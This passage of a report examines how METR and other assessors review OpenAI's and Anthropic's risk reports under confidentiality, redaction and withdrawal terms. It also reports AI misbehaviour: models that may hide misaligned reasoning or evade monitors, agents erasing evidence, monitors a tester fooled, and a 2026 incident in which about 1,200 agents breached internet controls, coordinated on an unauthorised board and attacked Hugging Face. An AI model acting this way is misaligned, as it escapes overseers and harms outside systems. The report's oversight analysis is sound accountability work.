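- **Methodology reviews**, in which outsiders assess OpenAI's methods and results. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could make them. It asked outsiders to review this work because few organisations could repeat it, and it later published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.
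- **Expert probing**, in which specialists try out a model on tasks from their own field. Biology experts used a helpful-only version of GPT-5 to judge how much it would help a novice compared with someone like themselves.

OpenAI offers to compensate all its assessors with money, free use of its models, or both. Some assessors, including METR, decline compensation, and none of the compensation depends on the results.

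OpenAI reviews and approves assessors' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, a broader review than the one METR had described. An assessor would welcome having a wrong date corrected, but a developer could also present its disagreement with a finding as a factual correction.

OpenAI attached excerpts from its contracts that show what counts as "confidential", which the Future of Life Institute's survey had left open. In one excerpt, the term covers the outputs of unreleased models and any work the assessor produces by using them. In another, it covers the assessor's work product in general and the terms of the agreement itself. An assessor may use its work for noncommercial research but must obtain OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's decision and does not limit the grounds for refusal.

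One excerpt exempts noncommercial research results that come from a publicly available version of the technology, and lifts confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. An assessor bound by that clause could publish what it learned from the public version of GPT-5, but would still need approval to publish results from a helpful-only variant, because OpenAI never released that variant.

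OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, and they appear to come from more than one type of contract, so METR may not have signed all of these clauses. Where they apply, they give OpenAI a veto over much of what an assessor learns before a model's release.

### Whether an uninvited assessor can apply

OpenAI's account does not describe how to apply for the kind of access METR had. It mentions "inviting external experts" and working with qualified organisations. It lists expertise, stable funding and rigorous methods as requirements for good evaluation, but does not explain how OpenAI judges whether an organisation meets them, whom a newcomer should contact or when OpenAI would reply.

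OpenAI has also offered outside researchers narrower ways to test its systems. In December 2024, *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for early access to OpenAI's next frontier models, to supplement, not replace, its work with established testing organisations. Researchers can also apply to OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which excludes ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable impact on safety or abuse. The bounty programme does not help researchers find out how OpenAI trained a model.

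OpenAI tends to use the same outside testers. It named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its independent private testers, alongside the American and British government institutes, in survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025. All three private testers worked on GPT-5. METR and Apollo Research were also among the four organisations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 for longer assessments inside the company. Their experience may well justify the choice, but an organisation that OpenAI passed over cannot tell which requirement it failed to meet.

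### Changes in 2026

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook covers the quality of evaluations but not the terms of publication. It recommends that reports describe the claim under test, the tools and computing budget, and the checks for cheating and sandbagging. The list does not include who had the right to approve the report, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation without telling readers about a veto.

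In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under the same NDA and approval requirement, and repeated its warning about formal oversight. OpenAI supplied updated answers to a newer questionnaire and told METR about internal incidents involving the model. METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR warned that if later models seemed better behaved, they might simply have learned to evade monitoring. It did not think a traditional pre-release evaluation could settle the matter, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

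Other terms did begin to change. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which calls for time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay harms the public less than a veto would, provided it has an end date.

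The limit on redactions is clearer in the assessments announced in November 2026, at least for Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's summary of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

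## Anthropic and METR: reviews of unredacted risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risks of its own models and gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish. METR then published its assessment of the report's argument and of whether Anthropic had good reason for its redactions. When METR assessed GPT-5, by contrast, it ran its own tests and asked OpenAI to confirm the facts behind them.

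The report concerned "sabotage risk", the chance that a model takes harmful actions of its own accord that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It mainly covered Claude Opus 4, with a briefer discussion of Opus 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as practice for a duty under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, that would apply once a model passed a certain capability threshold. Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 did not pass it, so nothing under the policy yet depended on the report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, both in this review and in three more in 2026, though it often found the supporting evidence or reasoning weak.

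### What METR could read

The review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft with its proposed redactions and replacement text. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, but could discuss it with the rest of METR's core staff only later. Anthropic asked for public comments on the argument and the redactions that revealed nothing confidential. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. Two evaluators bound by separate agreements could not safely share information without such permission.

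METR sorted the nonpublic evidence into three forms.

| Form | What METR received | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Existing internal documents | The unredacted report; a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team; sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour; the evidence behind Anthropic's ruling on the capability threshold | The redacted report and the internal team's review |
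| Written answers | Replies to an assurance checklist and to some follow-up questions | The wording of the checklist, and METR's remarks on a few of the replies |
| Conversations with staff | Calls about the follow-up questions, and a structured interview with one employee | METR's summary |

The checklist had the same purpose as the one METR had sent OpenAI, but different parts stayed secret. For GPT-5, readers got summaries of some answers but not the exact wording. For Opus 4, METR published every question but could not publish Anthropic's answers or reveal which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

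The printed checklist questions are precise. In one, METR asks Anthropic to confirm that it had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misaligned behaviour in its chain of thought. In another, METR asks whether the model does an unusual amount of computation between visible words, which could let it reason where nobody can read it. Even without the answers, the questions are some help to readers who know the field, because they can judge what METR thought to ask.

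### An answer that changed

In one of its first answers, Anthropic indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR then warned in its published review that the model might have learned to leave misaligned reasoning out of what it writes, and disclosed that Anthropic's confidential answers supported this concern.

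The first answer looks like an honest mistake, since Anthropic itself found the evidence against it. But a person needs to know what every training team did to fill in a checklist correctly, and METR learned of the problem only because it asked a second time. Bowman and colleagues say the work with both review teams supported changes to Anthropic's practices, including changes to training meant to make a model's reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Anthropic later published information about the training pressure in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

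METR also tried to check the answers independently. It asked to interview employees who had not seen them, so it could compare their beliefs with the company's answers. Anthropic openly called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can't know everything that a company's checklist covers. METR had also asked Anthropic to make the answers available to Anthropic's staff, some of whom might recognize errors and object.

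Another follow-up question was whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks. This answer is narrower than the question, because an employee might complain that a report is misleading without alleging a breach of that policy.

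### Four tests of a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria:

1. Scope: how much did Anthropic remove, and what kind of material was it?
2. Justification: does METR accept the reasons that Anthropic gave in public?
3. Balance: do the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: does any of the missing text bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

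METR found the redactions relatively small in scope. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and how its internal research was going. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred. Only someone who has read both versions can confirm this, and without that confirmation readers could suspect that Anthropic had quietly reworded other passages.

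Anthropic said it redacted material to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the redacted material fell into these categories and that competitors would plausibly benefit from it. METR also thought Anthropic had struck a reasonable balance, because publishing each item would either have done little for transparency or safety or have caused harm.

As written, the materiality test covers only the points on which METR disagrees with Anthropic. But a hidden fact may also be the reason a reviewer agrees, and the public needs to know about that just as much. METR did report such a case.

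### The redaction that mattered

Anthropic argued partly that people's experience with its earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, was a fair guide to how Opus 4 would behave if Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable. Because the argument depends on how much more capable Opus 4 was, Anthropic supported it with an estimate of "effective compute", the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. If a developer triples its computing power and makes its algorithms twice as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold.

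Anthropic redacted its estimate and details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. The redactions easily passed the first two tests, since they were small and a rival could use such figures to judge how efficiently Anthropic trains. They were also material, because METR considered the information especially important for judging what Opus 4 could do and whether the report applied to Opus 4.1. METR said no other redactions mattered to its assessment of the claims.

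METR still thought Anthropic was right to withhold the estimate and the details, but recommended that it summarise them. In the final public version, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute and some details of the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. This told readers what kind of evidence existed and who had seen it, but not whether the increase was twofold or twentyfold. Even a rough upper limit would have let them judge the continuity argument for themselves, perhaps with little harm to Anthropic.

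METR had pressed for more than the figure itself. Anthropic first shared a little about its method, then explained how it had estimated the gains from better algorithms and said whether the model's final score on a programming test matched earlier projections. METR could not directly verify the estimate. A reader who accepts the continuity argument therefore relies on METR's judgment that the figure supports it and on Anthropic's word that the figure is right.

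### Changes before publication

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR rates an issue as significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. Some of the 12 issues in the published version were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared. Anthropic also addressed some objections that METR had raised in conversation or in other messages.

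This improved the risk report but hid some of its history. The published review covers the draft of 26 October, two days before publication, so readers cannot see most of what METR objected to in August and September. If an outside reader has to point out many of a report's weaknesses, that is useful evidence about how well the developer assesses its own risks.

Some disagreements did not lead to revisions. Bowman and colleagues did not endorse every concern in the two reviews and thought more time would have settled some of them, but they chose to publish anyway.

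Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, under a mutual NDA. As with OpenAI, an informal understanding limited this review to catching leaks, and Anthropic made no changes.

### Opus 4.6 and the facts outside the report

METR repeated the exercise in February 2026 for Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published two reviews, one of the draft it received on 11 February and one of the version that Anthropic had revised by 3 March in response to METR's comments. The revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR recommends the earlier review because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Readers can therefore see METR's original objections, which they could not do in 2025.

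The draft had five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to the protection of intellectual property. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepted these labels overall but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate. METR found all five redactions reasonable, but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Even small corrections like these give a developer a reason to choose its labels carefully.

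METR also asked more than two dozen questions. Much of what Anthropic disclosed in reply had never been in the report, so there was nothing to redact. The four tests do not cover this problem, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included the information.

METR dealt with this material in two ways. Where an answer satisfied METR, it kept the objection in the review and marked it "resolved by private correspondence". For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR wanted to know why, and Anthropic gave an explanation that satisfied it. Readers of the review can see that Anthropic explained the change, but not what the explanation was.

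In other places METR published the fact itself. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training environments rewarded the model for seeking power, and METR disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff checked those environments by hand and found nothing that seemed more worrying. METR also reported methodological problems in Anthropic's experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on the test than Anthropic reported. These findings made METR a little less worried about the model and a little more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

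At Anthropic's request, METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the same subject that Anthropic had protected in 2025. METR said that none of its major conclusions depended on the information it removed.

Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto the entire review, though it did not. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future. Throughout the process, METR was allowed to say publicly that it was reviewing the report. This would have discouraged a veto, since outsiders would have noticed that a review they were expecting never appeared.

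### A miscount in a staff survey

METR next reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether AI could automate research and development. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic did not ask for comments on any specific redactions. Yet the section relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic summarised this evidence instead of publishing it with redactions. METR again did not judge whether Anthropic should have published more.

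Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement with some of the monitoring results, an internal review of the report, the survey questions and details of how it had followed up with participants. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five employees at first gave answers other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

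Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR objected that fifteen employees had answered no after the follow-up and one had not answered.

METR had missed this in March. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, it criticised Anthropic for following up selectively, but it relied on Anthropic's published account and stated that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones. The mistake emerged only when METR learned more about the follow-up conversations, and it received summaries rather than the conversations themselves.

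In May, METR (2026) again published its original review alongside a second version, and again recommended the original. The second version assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscount. Anthropic redacted neither version, though it still had a veto.

### When the reviewer's evidence disappears

In the autumn of 2026, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. For the section on automated research, it received a private version of the report as part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. The terms were clearer than before. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

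In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

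The public sentence was true according to Anthropic's central estimate, but it misled by omitting how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. A reviewer who checked only whether each deletion was justified could easily have missed this, but METR could compare the wording of both versions.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more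 than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have exposed commercial secrets and given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks that worried METR.

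McCandlish's argument is plausible, and it is a problem for the public because the most useful evidence is also the most useful to rivals. In 2025 METR could assure readers that only one group of redactions mattered, but a year later most of the best evidence was missing. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A second outside reader might reach a different conclusion from such ambiguous evidence, so the public has less reason to rely on the word of a single trusted reader.

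### Anthropic's policy on external review

The Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" for any future model that passed the relevant threshold. It would have to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Bowman and colleagues used the pilot to try out internal and external review as ways of checking such a case before one was required.

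Anthropic's current policy includes external reviews of its risk reports, and the Future of Life Institute gave it credit for this in July 2026. Thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of Anthropic's directors, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so. A request from the trust would at least mean that someone other than the managers who wrote the report had started the review. METR reviewed the August report because Anthropic had invited it to assess the speed of Anthropic's research.

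METR's access has changed with each engagement. It read an unredacted report and interviewed one employee in 2025, received a supplement about a single section in spring 2026, and saw results from unreleased models that autumn. Outsiders learned most of this from METR's accounts after each review ended. The publication rules also changed in October 2026, when Anthropic gave METR the right to publish some assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

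### Who chooses the reviewer and builds the case

A trusted reader of the full document can tell the public things it could not learn from a redacted version. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked its redactions, identified the one group of redactions that mattered, and found a miscounted answer and an understated estimate. Anthropic let METR publish the last two findings although neither was flattering, which is better evidence that METR is free to criticise than its mostly reassuring report on GPT-5.

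But Anthropic chose METR. A developer that wanted an easier review could hire a less demanding reviewer, provide the same documents and advertise the result in the same terms. METR's endorsement is credible because of its record and because it doesn't accept payment from AI companies. Readers would have to research any other reviewer themselves, and most won't do that.

The harder problem is that Anthropic chose the arguments and most of the evidence that METR reviewed. The four redaction tests apply to passages that Anthropic wrote and then removed, so they cannot uncover evidence that it never mentioned. METR tried to fill this gap with a 2025 checklist that asked Anthropic to confirm it had withheld nothing researchers would consider essential to judging the model's dangerous capabilities. However, the answer was Anthropic's own statement, and the public has not seen it.

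In its review of the February 2026 report, METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion largely because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer assessing an unreleased model would not have evidence from public use.

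## METR's 2026 assessment of four companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to AI models they were using internally, along with nonpublic information about how they used and supervised those models. METR published its findings on all four companies in one *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May 2026. Some of METR's earlier agreements had let a company block a report about itself. None of the four could block this report, but any of them could withdraw before publication without the public finding out.

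METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to detect or shut down.

### From internal models to a public report

The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR examined the most capable model each company had at the time, whether or not the company was about to release it. METR had observed with GPT-5 that testing at release comes late, and a developer can delay such testing by delaying the release. METR therefore assessed companies instead of individual models, in an exercise it could repeat periodically. The pilot combined capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment, which METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had described as separate lines of work.

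Each company gave METR access to its model's raw chain of thought and final replies. The companies also supplied nonpublic information on several subjects, which METR outlined in a later progress report. METR sorted its evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether they could get away with it).

| Evidence from the companies | What it helped METR judge |
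|---|---|
| How staff used AI agents in their work | Means |
| Incidents in which agents had misbehaved | Motive |
| The incentives that training gave the models | Motive |
| Results of staff attacks on their own systems, and of experiments on models with deliberately created flaws | Motive |
| Facts about the models' architecture | Opportunity: whether a model could reason where no monitor can read it |
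| Statements that the company had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible | Opportunity: whether monitors could trust what they read |
| Monitoring arrangements, and cases of misleading reasoning | Opportunity |

Some of the 2026 assessment matches METR's earlier assurance checklists. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether Claude Opus 4 did an unusual amount of computation between visible words, but could not publish the answer. In 2026 it published an answer to much the same question for all four companies, reporting that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them in the chain of thought. Besides using what the companies told it about reasoning, METR tested how well models performed on four benchmarks without reasoning.

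Such an answer is probably easier to publish when every company gives the same one, because no competitor learns that it is ahead or behind. If one company's model had worked differently, the answer might have revealed a valuable design secret. That company would then have had the strongest reason to withhold the answer just when the public most needed it.

METR combined this material with its own tests, system cards and published research, and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved what nonpublic information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a courtesy draft one week before planned publication. It made minor edits after reading their comments, either for accuracy or to add information. The report came out about nine weeks after the assessment window closed, and METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months.

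The evidence was uneven across companies. In a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. METR published some of these results for the first time in the *Frontier Risk Report*. Readers know about this weakness because Anthropic let a tester in. Other companies' monitors may have been just as weak, but METR had not tested them in this way.

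### What each company controlled

According to METR, the pilot agreements did not let any company approve the industry-wide report. They did give each company the following options:

- It could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the inclusion of any nonpublic information about itself.
- It could redact or anonymise any nonpublic information about itself.
- It could comment on the courtesy draft, which METR sent as a notice and not as a request for approval.

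In posts collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR said the companies had "no editorial control". This is true of METR's conclusions, and it is an improvement on the GPT-5 report, which OpenAI had the right to approve. But the companies still controlled much of the evidence, and without that evidence, METR's conclusions will persuade only readers who already trust METR.

Anonymity can also mislead. If METR reports that an agent at an unnamed company erased evidence of its actions, the public learns that such things happen, which it might not have learned if METR had to name the company. But all four companies come under suspicion, including three that did nothing wrong, and journalists do not know which one to ask.

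### The redaction summary statement

METR placed a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, assuring readers that the participating companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except what the report explicitly notes. An exception would make the statement "qualified", a term financial auditors also use for an opinion with a stated reservation. Without this assurance, a reader who sees only the redacted text cannot know whether the missing evidence would change the conclusions.

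METR's statement about redactions does not tell readers how many there were, which companies made them or what they concerned. METR mentioned only redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgment. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not qualify its statement to reflect this. A reader who finds the published examples thin cannot tell whether METR had few examples or the companies cut the best ones.

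A company might also redact ten minor incidents that do not affect the conclusion individually but may together show a pattern. METR could take such a pattern into account because it had seen all ten, but readers are not told how many incidents were removed, so they cannot suspect a pattern from the number. The statement also does not cover facts that a company never gave METR.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, has since argued for a stricter standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wants evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She writes that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. The redaction summary statement requires outsiders to trust METR's judgment on such questions, because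 METR has to decide which evidence is important.

Cotra's argument is persuasive because the field has no settled way to measure the risk that people lose control of AI. Financial auditors have shared standards for deciding whether an omission is too small to matter, but two competent AI researchers could read the same unredacted file and disagree about which parts were essential. Cotra adds that if evaluators publish only their verdicts, nobody can easily tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She accepts that intellectual property and limited staff time make complete transparency impossible.

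### What METR left out

METR also left some things out itself. It depends on good working relationships with the companies and acknowledges that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

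Any careful author drops claims that are weak and marginal. Doing so would bias the report only if METR kept equally weak claims that flattered the companies, and readers cannot check whether it did. The high bar for contesting redactions is more worrying. METR let some cuts pass partly to preserve goodwill, then had to decide whether those cuts were important enough to mention. An assessor in that position has some incentive to conclude that they were not.

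The report does not compare the companies, so customers and legislators learn that the quality of monitoring varied but not which company to press for improvements. The Future of Life Institute ranks developers using public documents, whereas METR saw nonpublic evidence from four of them and did not rank them. If METR had ranked the companies, however, any that expected to come last would have had a strong reason not to take part.

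METR stands by its conclusions but warns that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. One reader commented on METR's online summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. A company's option to leave silently is good evidence for that view.

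### If one of five companies withdraws

Companies received the private report before disclosures were approved, so a company could read METR's findings and then decide whether to stay in the assessment. In a hypothetical exercise with five companies, the assessor counts how often agents evaded their monitors in one month.

| Company | Incidents found | Incidents in the public report if E leaves |
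|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 12 | Company absent |
| Average | 4 | 2 |

If Company E reads its private report and withdraws, the published average is half the true one, and the highest figure falls from 12 to 3. Understating the highest figure is probably the worse error, because a single badly supervised company could cause a disaster however careful the other four are. The direction of the bias is also predictable, because although a company may leave for an innocent reason, such as a shortage of staff, one with embarrassing results has much more to gain by leaving.

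A reader cannot detect any of this, because the assessor would publish the same report if it had worked with only four companies from the start. For all the reader knows, the assessor never approached company E, or E declined at the outset. The assessor could still discuss E's public models and system cards, but not the 12 incidents.

The redaction summary statement would not alert readers either. The assessor could truthfully write that no participating company had redacted anything important, because E would have left. If E had stayed and redacted its 12 incidents, the assessor could have warned readers that important evidence was missing. Under these terms, a company with something serious to hide is better protected by leaving than by redacting.

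No public evidence suggests that a company left METR's pilot, but the terms would have kept a withdrawal secret.

There is a reasonable defence of allowing silent withdrawal in a first attempt. With no established template, the companies had to agree to a process whose demands they could not fully predict. If withdrawals were public, outsiders might treat them as confessions, and cautious lawyers would advise companies not to start. Evidence from four companies under weak terms is better than no evidence. This defence weakens each time METR repeats the exercise, because the companies then know what they are agreeing to. Naming the participants at the start would be a simple safeguard, because readers could then notice if one withdrew. METR was free to do this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6.

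### What METR's staff may say

METR's employees could not have corrected a mistaken impression by telling a journalist about a withdrawal, because its confidentiality policy covers its relationships with developers as well as its access to their models. METR described this policy as of 17 February 2026, the day after the assessment window opened. Staff label Slack channels and documents using six confidentiality levels, which range from public to siloed within METR.

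Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may generate or see its output. They work from a secret copy of METR's code. If the model's codename is "playful-panda", they call its developer the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. METR runs background checks on new employees and trains them one-to-one. It logs slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong.

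The policy lists easy mistakes. A screen outside a meeting room may display the name of a calendar event, or a colleague may overhear a conversation through a thin wall. An employee may also reveal confidential information by betting on a public prediction market when he has inside knowledge of the subject.

The restrictions on public comment affect outsiders most. METR's staff may point out that a company's published safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, or that one model outperformed another in METR's tests. Outside official communications, METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to being able to do a certain task.

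Suppose a journalist asks a METR researcher whether any company has a model that can do a month of engineering work unaided. If METR's researchers answered "no" whenever they knew of no such model and declined to comment whenever they knew of one, journalists would soon work out that "no comment" meant yes. The researchers can therefore keep such a model secret only if they also decline to comment when they know of none.

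Without this protection for their information, developers would share much less. But a legislator deciding whether a law is urgent would badly want to know whether such a model exists. The rule that staff must rely on public information can also mislead people. Suppose the best public model can handle a day's work, and a researcher has privately tested one that can handle a week's. He may describe the public evidence accurately, but listeners who know where he works may assume that he would sound more alarmed if he knew of anything worse. He can avoid giving that impression by declining to comment, but he must do so often enough that listeners can't infer anything from it.

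Because of the exception for official communications, METR's inside knowledge reaches the public mainly through its reports. Employees can also discuss a report once it is published. For example, after METR reported on Anthropic in November 2026, Cotra commented that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes her as saying that she based this on her reading of METR's report and the policy.

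### The second round

In May, METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. By November, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed one further exercise, dated August to October 2026. The dates match METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae. That investigation covered only Anthropic, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms, so it did not repeat the four-company assessment or show whether Google, Meta and OpenAI would accept stricter terms.

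METR obtained more detailed evidence from Anthropic than it had described receiving from the four companies. According to METR's summary, quoted by Thezvi, the data included test scores for internal models, measures of computing use, spending on AI agents, staff numbers and about 15 interviews. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews in advance, and in a few cases it refused to provide relevant information. It also redacted METR's detailed description of the data, leaving the summary in its place. METR referred to several unreleased models by codenames that Anthropic had shared, and understood that Anthropic used different ones internally.

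Since the pilot, METR had gained an explicit right to disclose redactions and how they affected its findings. In its accompanying review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR replaced the pilot's general assurance with a statement that the review describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

The new wording did not give the public more evidence, and Anthropic still cut most of the best material from the roughly 100-page report that METR had submitted. But readers knew that evidence was missing, so they could discount the conclusions or look for another way to obtain the evidence. Thezvi endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought legislators should want to see the full report.

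Anthropic accepted a further change in October 2026 for METR's separate work inside the company. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may publicly explain what kind of information Anthropic has removed and whether it considers the removal justified. In the pilot, METR weighed its objections to redactions against its relationships with the companies, and readers did not learn which redactions it disputed. The right to object publicly does not remove that pressure, but it lets METR disclose a disagreement even if Anthropic keeps the redaction.

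METR has also published a proposal for how developers could work with it to produce and share evidence about loss of control. The proposal covers whether training may be hiding signs of worse behaviour, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up a developer's own progress. Because the proposal is public, outsiders can at least ask a developer whether it has accepted it.

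## Incident investigators and embedded evaluators in 2026

In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal cybersecurity test got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that communicated on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

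Later that month, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI reached an agreement with METR on 29 July and announced the work the same day (OpenAI, 2026). The two had to settle terms while OpenAI was still finding out what had happened.

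### Seven questions

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and agreed to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

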